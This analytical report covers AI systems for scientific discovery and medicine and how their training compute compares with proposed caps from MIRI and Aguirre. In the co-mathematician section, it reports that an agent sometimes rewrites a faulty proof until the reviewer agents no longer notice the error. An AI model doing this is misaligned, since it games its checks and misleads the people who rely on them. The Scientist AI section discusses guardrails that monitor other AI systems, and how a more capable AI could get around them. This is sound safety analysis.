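Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents, each a copy of Gemini with its own instructions and tools. As *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) explains, a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, sometimes with hundreds of papers attached, and the agents generate hypotheses. They criticise one another's hypotheses, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the better ones. Google has applied the system to finding new uses for existing drugs, choosing targets for new drugs and explaining how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

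The best-known results are drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) examines which claims such results justify. The drugs worked on cells in a dish, and experts guided the process. The results therefore show that the system proposed candidates that passed these laboratory tests, but not that the candidates help patients or that the system would have found them unaided.

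According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), language models are good at this work because their breadth lets them connect distant fields and propose mechanisms in fluent scientific prose. But fluency has little to do with truth, and a model may present a known idea as new or invent a mechanism that makes no physical sense. The review recommends that separate modules decide which hypotheses to accept. Novikov and colleagues contrast AlphaEvolve, which can run for a long time without accumulating errors because an evaluator checks everything, with the co-scientist, which states both its ideas and its criteria in words.

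The co-scientist probably depends more on scale than AlphaEvolve does. With a weaker base model, AlphaEvolve would get worse proposals but equally reliable scores, while the co-scientist would get worse proposals and worse criticism of them.

Google's AI co-mathematician has shown the same weakness in practice. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026, *AI co-mathematician*) built it on commercially available Gemini models with no extra training. A coordinating agent agrees a question with the mathematician, then assigns parallel lines of work, such as searching the literature, writing code or attempting a proof. Reviewer agents must all approve a report before the system can mark it as finished. Occasionally, an agent that can't repair a faulty proof keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the error. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes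 proofs a computer can verify. For mathematics that existing formal libraries cover, the check would then not depend on how good the reviewers are.

A few mathematicians have used the system on their own problems. Marc Lackenby gave it an open question about finite groups, which are algebraic structures that can be defined by a list of rules. He wanted to know whether every finite group has a list where removing any rule would make the group infinite. The system produced a proof, but a reviewer agent found a gap in it. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap, and the answer turned out to be yes. Other users found the system less helpful, and Lackenby thinks it works best for people who already know the area.

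Epoch AI tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in spring 2026. One of the mathematicians who wrote the problems recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each was meant to occupy a professional or a very gifted graduate student. Epoch staff entered the problems themselves so that Google couldn't see them. The system solved 23 of 48 (48%), including three that no earlier system had solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had scored 19%.

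The co-mathematician's software more than doubled the score without any training, so a training cap of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP would not prevent such a gain. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Epoch's usual test limits how many tokens a model can use, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and up to 48 hours per problem. Epoch also corrected the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The result is no longer near the top, since a better model scored much higher within months. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4.

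### Two claims from autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* mentions a result on where the Riemann zeta function can't be zero and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of objects. The Hodge proof didn't go through the standard procedure, and OpenAI warns that results without formal proofs may contain errors.

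A Lean proof is strong evidence that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement means what the manuscript claims or that mathematicians will find it interesting. The other claims rest only on OpenAI's own account so far. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, which is very likely above MIRI's cap and could be above or below Aguirre's.

Anthropic's main scientific claim of the season is harder to assess. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much credit Claude deserved. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have saved some time on work already well advanced, which is a much smaller benefit to weigh against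 a cap than a new discovery.

### Language models retrained on scientific data

Some developers take an existing language model and continue its training on molecules, cells or scientific papers. Researchers can then ask the model questions in ordinary language and draw on knowledge from outside the specialist data. Developers of biology models more often start from smaller models. Of the 1,196 models Epoch AI surveyed, 253 were fine-tuned, most often from protein models. ESM-2 was by far the most common base, used for 58 of them.

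Three examples give quite different results under MIRI's draft. The figures in the table are based on the 6 × N × D rule and the developers' published sizes. As with the materials model UMA, N includes only the parameters active for each token.

| Model | Base model | Training of the base (FLOP) | Further training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2S-Scale 27B | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens | **2.1 × 10^24** | 1.6 × 10^20 |
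| NatureLM 8B | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| Intern-S1 | Qwen3, 22 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens | **4.8 × 10^24** | **8.4 × 10^23** |

C2S-Scale, from Google and Yale, writes each cell as a "sentence" of gene names, with the most active gene first. In October 2025 Google reported that the model had predicted that an existing drug, silmitasertib, would make certain tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a low level of an immune signal was already present. Tests on cells supported the prediction. Google says that smaller versions of the model missed this dependence, which is some evidence that scale helps, though it comes from a single case that the developers chose. MIRI's draft would stop anyone from training Gemma 2 27B, the general model behind C2S-Scale, again, but the further training that produced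 C2S-Scale is small enough that it wouldn't need approval.

The 8-billion-parameter version of NatureLM, Microsoft's model for molecules, proteins, DNA and materials, could be built entirely under the low cap in MIRI's draft. Its base model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, and the scientific training took less than 10^22. These figures don't apply to a larger version, which has a different base model.

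Intern-S1, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, exceeds two of the compute limits in MIRI's draft. Training its base model took almost five times the compute cap. The developers then trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific, which took over eight times the compute the draft would allow for further training of an existing model. Permission to use existing models therefore wouldn't be enough to build another system like Intern-S1.

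All three are far below Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. Even Intern-S1's base and further training together total about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the cap.

### General models that operate specialised ones

A general model can also pass scientific calculations to a specialised one. In July 2026 Basecamp Research (2026) connected two versions of EDEN, its DNA model, to Claude and to Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for life scientists. A researcher describes what she needs in plain language, Claude calls EDEN with the right inputs, and EDEN does the biological calculation.

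Anthropic's *EDEN by Basecamp Research* lists two functions that Claude can call. One generates antimicrobial peptides, short protein fragments that kill bacteria, with a predicted potency against 11 drug-resistant strains. The other estimates how likely a protein is to provoke an immune response, which helps in choosing a vaccine target. Basecamp says that, given one protein that provokes a response and one that doesn't, this second function ranks them correctly 85% of the time. It also says that one designed peptide worked about as well in infected mice as a last-resort antibiotic. Anthropic says it can't verify that the tools in its directory work as intended.

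Claude makes this work more convenient and perhaps adds judgement in planning it. A biologist who can program could use EDEN without Claude, and a much smaller language model could probably fill in the inputs, since the list of functions is short. Losing access to new versions of Claude would matter less to this work than losing new versions of EDEN, which is itself over MIRI's cap. In some fields the specialised part can be tiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) highlights a protein model with 111 million parameters that outperformed the previous leading method.

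EDEN's successors may be much larger. Basecamp wants to expand its DNA collection a hundredfold in two years, with help from Anthropic, Nvidia and others. That is far faster than its earlier pace, and it would end the data shortage that otherwise keeps DNA models well below Aguirre's cap. A model of EDEN's size, trained in one pass over a hundred times as much DNA, would take about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. With around 170 billion parameters instead of 28 billion, it would reach 10^27, though Basecamp might not pay for such a run.

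### Scientist AI and the scale of a safer design

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build Scientist AI, a system that would help with science without becoming an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the design. The system would only estimate how probable an answer is, given a question and everything it has learned, and would have no goals and take no actions.

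One part, the world model, proposes theories that might explain the data. Each theory gets a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × (prior probability of the theory)

The prior probability falls exponentially with the length of the theory, so simple explanations start ahead. The other part, the inference machine, averages over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory) × P(answer if the theory is true)

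Suppose that two theories fit the data equally well, so each gets a weight of 0.5, and that a proposed action has a 40% chance of causing harm according to one and none according to the other. An ordinary model might use only the theory that predicts no harm. Scientist AI would output a 20% chance of harm, and software that blocks any action with a risk above, say, 1% would block this one. Bengio would use Scientist AI in this way as a guardrail for other AI systems, and *AI Safety* (2026) gives it the same supervisory role.

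These formulas do not specify a model size. The design's proponents argue that a world model needs far less real data than a language model, because describing how the world works is simpler than answering every question about it. In their example, the rules of Go take a page of code, but playing well takes a large network.

A compute cap is a problem for this system because it relies on a large neural network. Exact averaging over all theories is impossible, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates it, and the approximation improves with compute. The network learns partly from artificial examples that the world model generates, so it never runs out of data. The 2025 paper recommends making the network as large as resources allow, and treats this as a safety feature because more compute should bring the estimates closer to the correct probabilities.

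A guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or that AI may find a way around it. If powerful models already exist when a cap takes effect, a new guardrail trained below 10^24 FLOP might be too weak to supervise them. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times that much compute to train. The developer could start from an equally strong existing model, but MIRI's draft would allow only 10^23 FLOP for turning it into a Scientist AI. Inspectors would also have to approve the training method, which is quite new. Aguirre's cap is much higher, but it counts the compute used to generate artificial training examples, so a guardrail could reach the limit before the agent it is supposed to match.

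All this assumes that the method works at scale. As of 2025, its proponents had tried the key techniques only on specialised problems, with networks far smaller than frontier models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the argument depends on assumptions about how training behaves. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded, announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero calls essential for training and testing the main components at scale. The size of those runs is unknown.

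Scientist AI has no autonomy, so it would fit Aguirre's definition of a tool at any size, but his cap would still forbid it above 10^27 FLOP. One reason to cap Scientist AI is that, as its proponents accept, someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. A cap that exempted non-agentic models would have to address this risk.

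### Which systems could be rebuilt

The table treats each system as if its developers had to start again after the cap took effect. "Existing models only" means the system could continue as long as the rules let people run models trained before the cap, but nobody could train a new base model of the same size. "Probably" marks cases where the base model's training compute is unpublished.

| System | MIRI's cap, 10^24 | Aguirre's cap, 10^27 |
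|---|---|---|
| FunSearch with StarCoder | **Could be rebuilt** | Could be rebuilt |
| NatureLM 8B | **Could be rebuilt** | Could be rebuilt |
| AlphaEvolve | Existing models only; a weaker version could be rebuilt | Probably could be rebuilt |
| AI co-scientist | Existing models only; untested with a small base | Probably could be rebuilt |
| AI co-mathematician | Existing models only; untested with a small base | Probably could be rebuilt |
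| C2S-Scale 27B | Existing models only | Could be rebuilt |
| EDEN operated by Claude | Existing models only | EDEN yes; Claude unknown |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | Existing model only | Unknown |
| A new Intern-S1 | **Could not exist**, even on an existing base | Could be rebuilt |
| Scientist AI trained from scratch at today's frontier scale | **Could not exist** | Possible up to the cap |

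## Medical systems built on general language models

Some medical AI does a single job, such as grading photographs of the eye, and takes very little compute to train. Systems that talk with patients, search their records or advise clinicians usually run on a general language model. Two of the best-studied advisers use GPT-4o and Gemini, which are very probably above MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and below Aguirre's cap of 10^27. In a large randomised trial, one of these advisers improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but made no clear difference to patients' health.

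### Image readers

A narrow image reader learns from pictures that doctors have labelled. Suppose a developer trains one to grade diabetic eye disease on EyePACS, a collection of about 199,000 photographs of the retina. A mid-sized image network needs perhaps 10^10 FLOP to process a photograph and three times as much to learn from it. With 100 passes over the collection, training takes:

(3 × 10^10) × 199,000 × 100 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

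That is less than a millionth of MIRI's cap.

MedSigLIP, which Google released in 2025, is much larger. It turns a medical image into a list of numbers that a simple program can use to sort images by disease. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), it has 400 million parameters. Google started from a general image model, SigLIP, and trained it further on about 33 million medical images with captions. These made up only 2% of the mix, so one pass over them involved about 1.7 billion images in all. If the model divides each image into 4,096 patches, as SigLIP does at the resolution Google used, and each patch counts as a token, the further training took:

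6 × (4 × 10^8) × 4,096 × (1.7 × 10^9) = 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

Ten passes would still use less than a fifth of MIRI's cap. A lineage rule would add SigLIP's original training, but that training alone would have needed about 100 billion images at this resolution to reach the cap.

Specialised data seems to matter more than model size for reading medical images. MedGemma is a family of medical language models that process images with MedSigLIP. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares an updated 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger general model. MedGemma graded 76.8% of retinal photographs correctly, against 63.4% for Gemini, and correctly answered 70.0% of questions about tissue samples, against 59.1%. Gemini did better on skin conditions, with 84.0% against 73.5%.

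The comparison is biased towards MedGemma, which was trained on other images from some of the same collections. On two collections of chest X-rays that were new to it, the original MedGemma 4B scored a few points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on one and a few points lower on the other. Even if the two models perform equally well, radiologists and pathologists would lose little under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

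### MedGemma and the sizes of Gemma 3

MedGemma also answers medical questions in text, and here size matters more. Google built it on Gemma 3, a general language model that comes in several sizes. The reported training sets are 14 trillion tokens for the 27B version, 12 trillion for the 12B and 4 trillion for the 4B. By the 6 × N × D rule:

- 27B: 6 × (27 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP
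- 12B: 6 × (12 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP
- 4B: 6 × (4 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Only the 27B version of MedGemma exceeds MIRI's cap, by a factor of 2.3. All three versions are hundreds of times below Aguirre's cap, although his rule would also count the compute used to train the larger teacher model from which MedGemma learned. Google doesn't say how large that teacher is. If training it took about 10^26 FLOP, like the frontier models discussed earlier, the total would still be about a tenth of Aguirre's cap.

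The medical training itself used relatively little compute. For the 4B model, Google made about five passes over its medical images, which were a tenth of the mix, for a total of about 1.7 billion examples. Assuming 1,000 tokens per example, which is probably high, the run took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is within MIRI's 10^23 limit for further training, though it would need approval. The text-only 27B model skipped this stage and was instead trained on about 400,000 medical questions, which take under 10^20 FLOP per pass. As with C2S-Scale, MIRI's draft would allow the medical training but not a new 27B base model trained on as much text as the original.

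The table shows how the different model sizes score on medical benchmarks. MedQA has four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedXpertQA is harder and has ten options per question, so guessing gets 10%. EHRNoteQA asks about the contents of patients' records. All scores are percentages from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. The compute figures cover only the base model.

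| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MedQA | MedXpertQA (text) | EHRNoteQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 9.6 × 10^22 | 64.4 | 14.2 | 79.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 9.6 × 10^22 | 69.1 | 16.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | About 8.6 × 10^23, if trained on 36 trillion tokens | 76.8 | 17.5 | 90.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | **2.3 × 10^24** | 85.3 | 21.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unpublished | 95.1 | 78.2 | 95.0 |

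The largest Gemma 3 model that MIRI's cap allows, the 12B, has no medical version to test. MedGemma's 2026 update covers only the 4B size. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, may be the best stand-in. If Alibaba trained it on the 36 trillion tokens reported for other Qwen3 models, its language training was just under the cap. It had no special medical training, but it matched MedGemma 27B on patients' records and scored 8.5 points lower on MedQA.

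That gap probably overstates how much the cap would reduce performance. A developer could give the Qwen model MedGemma's medical training, which raised Gemma 3 4B's MedQA score by 14 points. Or the developer could keep the model at 27 billion parameters and stop training after 6.2 trillion tokens, which would take 10^24 FLOP.

The gap is much larger on the hard questions, and it lies between MedGemma 27B and the frontier. MedGemma 27B is over MIRI's cap but gets only about a fifth of MedXpertQA right, while Gemini 3 Pro gets more than three-quarters. Some of this difference must come from training Gemini to reason at length, not from pre-training compute. Aguirre's cap would probably allow a model like Gemini 3 Pro, while MIRI's would stop developers well short of one unless better methods closed the gap.

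Exam scores are also imperfect evidence. MedQA is old and public, and Google trained MedGemma on its practice questions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* warns that newer models' high scores on such tests may partly reflect leaked answers. It also describes a more realistic test, in which the model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient and orders examinations. MedGemma 27B beat human physicians on one version of this test, but the 4B models had trouble even following the instructions.

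### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Since 2024 Penda has used AI Consult, a tool that checks the officer's work. When the officer finishes typing in a field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and an explanation. Green means no concern, and yellow is a warning the officer may open or ignore. Red triggers a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes the decision. Penda built the tool by writing instructions for GPT-4o, including Kenyan guidelines and examples of each colour, without training a model.

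*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of about 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits had used it, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

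Patients didn't report a clear benefit. In a follow-up call eight days later, which only about 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the improvement in error rates may reflect longer notes rather than better care, because the raters saw only the written record and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

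In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial with better follow-up, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

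Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. But the clinics contributed patients very unevenly to the two groups. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions.

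Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. However, the tool made no clear difference to whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, or to how they managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

Michigan Public (2026) reports a case where the tool may have mattered a great deal. A clinical officer heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, after a check by AI Consult, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed the defect on any other day. A trial that counts failures within two weeks might not include such a case.

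### AMIE in Boston

AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, talks to patients directly. Most studies of it have used actors, but *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 real patients of a Boston clinic in 2025. Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked questions, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the clinician. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

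None of the physicians had to, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. For the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, Brodeur and colleagues looked up the final diagnosis eight weeks later. It was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and on its list in 90%.

Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' as about equally good, but rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had examined the patients, and many had read AMIE's list of diagnoses first, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients did better because of AMIE. It also excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

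Google has since extended AMIE to process live video and audio. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a pilot of video calls with actors playing patients, in which AMIE scored 97.5% for reasoning and diagnosis and primary care doctors scored 76.2%. This is weaker evidence than the Boston study because software did the scoring and no real patients took part.

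### The base models and the caps

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute. If it is within the range estimated for GPT-4 (2–5 × 10^25 FLOP), it is at least 20 times MIRI's cap and at most a twentieth of Aguirre's. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google hasn't published Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute either.

Hospitals can also use open models. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital runs on its own computers. Over five months, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it. In the pilot, they mostly used it to summarise records, find information and draft notes. The assistant runs on Qwen3-235B, the same base model as Intern-S1.

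| System | Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI's cap, 10^24 | Aguirre's cap, 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-disease reader (hypothetical) | None | 6 × 10^17 | Under | Under |
| MedSigLIP | SigLIP | 1.7 × 10^22 per pass, without SigLIP | Under | Under |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 9.6 × 10^22 | Under | Under |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | **Over** | Under |
| Hospital records assistant | Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | **Over** | Under |
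| AI Consult | GPT-4o | Unpublished | **Very probably over** | Probably under |
| AMIE | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Flash | Unpublished | **Pro very probably over**, Flash unknown | Probably under |

All of these systems could keep running under MIRI's draft, which also allows exceptions for medical technology. But Penda can use GPT-4o only as long as OpenAI offers it, while the hospital has its own copy of Qwen3.

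Penda might not need a model as large as GPT-4o. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda can swap in any other model. On MedQA, GPT-4o scored 86.5%, and MedGemma 27B scored 87.7% with extra computation per question. If exam scores reflect how well a model would work in AI Consult, a model only slightly over MIRI's cap could replace GPT-4o.

### Whether better models would help patients more

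Most evidence from clinics suggests that how people use the advice limits the benefit more than the model does. During the first month of the 2025 Penda study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues to coach clinicians and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. The reduction rose to 13% with the same model. In the 2026 trial, which added no such incentives, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%.

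Penda had already achieved a large improvement without a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced simple decision trees for common conditions, alongside other efforts to improve quality, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. The trees covered few conditions, so Penda later added AI.

The gap between a model's knowledge and its usefulness may be wider still when patients use it alone. In an Oxford study of 1,298 people in Britain, participants read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that those with a chatbot decided no better than those using other methods, such as an internet search. According to InfoCom's *Τα γλωσσικά μοντέλα αποτυγχάνουν να βοηθήσουν τους ασθενείς στη λήψη ιατρικών αποφάσεων* (2026), the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3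 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. Users often left out important details, and the models mixed good and bad suggestions. More knowledge wouldn't fix this by itself, since these older models could already name relevant conditions, but a model that asked better questions might.

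Speed also affects the choice of model. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because advice is useless once the patient has left the room. The Boston team switched from Gemini Pro to Gemini Flash because Pro kept patients waiting, and the team expected to lose little accuracy. OpenAI says scores on HealthBench, its own medical test, doubled between GPT-4o and its later model o3, while adoption in clinics stayed slow.

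Capability still matters in some ways. Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 safety reports and found three in which AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer course, including one about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. A better model might have suggested the safer course. Fewer mistaken alerts might also make clinicians more willing to trust the correct ones. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those chosen by physicians. That fits the Boston ratings, but it isn't clear that more training compute would lead to less expensive recommendations.

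None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians or patients in real clinics to a larger or a smaller model, so the effect of a cap on patients is still a guess. Penda could cheaply test part of this using AI Consult's mode in which the model checks each visit but the clinician sees no alerts. It could run GPT-4o and a model trained below 10^24 FLOP side by side in this mode and ask physicians which alerts were right.

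## How capable an assistant can be below each cap

GPT-4o, the model behind Penda's AI Consult, probably took almost forty times MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP to train. By 2026 a much smaller model, very probably trained below that cap, scored well above GPT-4o on a broad measure of capability. Assistants of this size can hold a conversation, translate, explain schoolwork and write short programs. They are much worse at obscure facts and long tasks, and part of their skill comes from larger models whose training would have exceeded the cap.

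### The largest models that fit

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more parameters and more training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a language model's error was lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, now called the Chinchilla ratio after the model they trained with it. If D = 20 × N, the usual rule becomes:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

At about 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 allows about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. A thousand times as much compute makes the model only about 32 times larger, because the training data has to grow too.

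Few developers still follow the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. It gives the best model for a given training budget, but running the model also takes compute, about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. If users send and receive 10 trillion tokens, a 91-billion-parameter model trained at this ratio with 10^24 FLOP would need 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to serve them, nearly twice its training compute. A 20-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute, on 8 trillion tokens, would need less than a quarter as much to serve them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of data to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models were trained on about 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

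Mixture-of-experts models can fit more parameters under the same compute cap. Most of their layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. As with the materials model UMA, only the parameters active for each token count as N. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active because each token passes through only 6 of 64 experts, plus 2 that are always on. Training it on about 7.2 trillion tokens took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 6.9 × 10^23 if every parameter had been active.

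The table assumes that one parameter in twenty is active in the mixture-of-experts models.

| Design | MIRI's cap, 10^24 | Sanders–Casar line, 10^25 | Aguirre's cap, 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 91 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | 290 billion, 5.8 trillion | 2.9 trillion, 58 trillion |
| Dense, 400 tokens per parameter | 20 billion, 8.2 trillion | 65 billion, 26 trillion | 650 billion, 260 trillion |
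| Mixture of experts, 400 tokens per active parameter | 20 billion active of 410 billion, 8.2 trillion | 65 billion of 1.3 trillion, 26 trillion | 650 billion of 13 trillion, 260 trillion |

Some developers train on far more than 400 tokens per parameter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has only 5.1 billion active parameters, yet its training took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If all of that compute went to pre-training, the model processed around 160 trillion tokens, or 31,000 for each active parameter.

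Parameters that require almost no arithmetic use up very little of a compute cap. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team added 51 billion parameters in the form of lookup tables. The model looks up short sequences of tokens in these tables, which are kept in ordinary computer memory. In a smaller test model, similar tables raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 45.4 to 47.9, with negligible extra computation per token. Larger tables kept reducing prediction error, but scores on several of the benchmarks levelled off.

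### Where the known models stand

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into a single number. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scores 150. Most of the ECI scores are uncertain by several points. The compute figures below are Epoch's estimates, except where the table gives a limit in tokens, which comes from the 6 × N × D rule.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
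|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | February 2026 | **Below 10^24** unless it saw over 56 trillion tokens | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
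| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Below 10^25 unless it saw over 52 trillion tokens | 152 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | No estimate | 159 |

Training compute is a poor guide to capability when models come from different years and companies. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about the same as Grok 4 with perhaps a ninetieth of the compute. The comparison makes Kimi look somewhat better than it should, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as inefficient for their size.

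Epoch AI had to infer GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then estimated GPT-4o's compute from the curves. On models where Epoch could check the answer, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even a much larger error wouldn't bring GPT-4o under MIRI's cap.

The method doesn't work for reasoning models because they do extra computation while answering, which changes the usual relationship between score and training compute. This is one reason Epoch lists no compute figure for leading closed models of 2026 such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of these models exceeds Aguirre's cap.

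A company can now improve its best model without making its largest training run larger, so trends in training compute don't show how capable an assistant can be below a cap. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolates growth of 4.6 times a year in the largest training run. At that pace, starting from Grok 3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26, the largest run would have crossed 10^27 around August 2025. But Grok 4 used about the same amount as Grok 3, and GPT-5 seems to have used much less.

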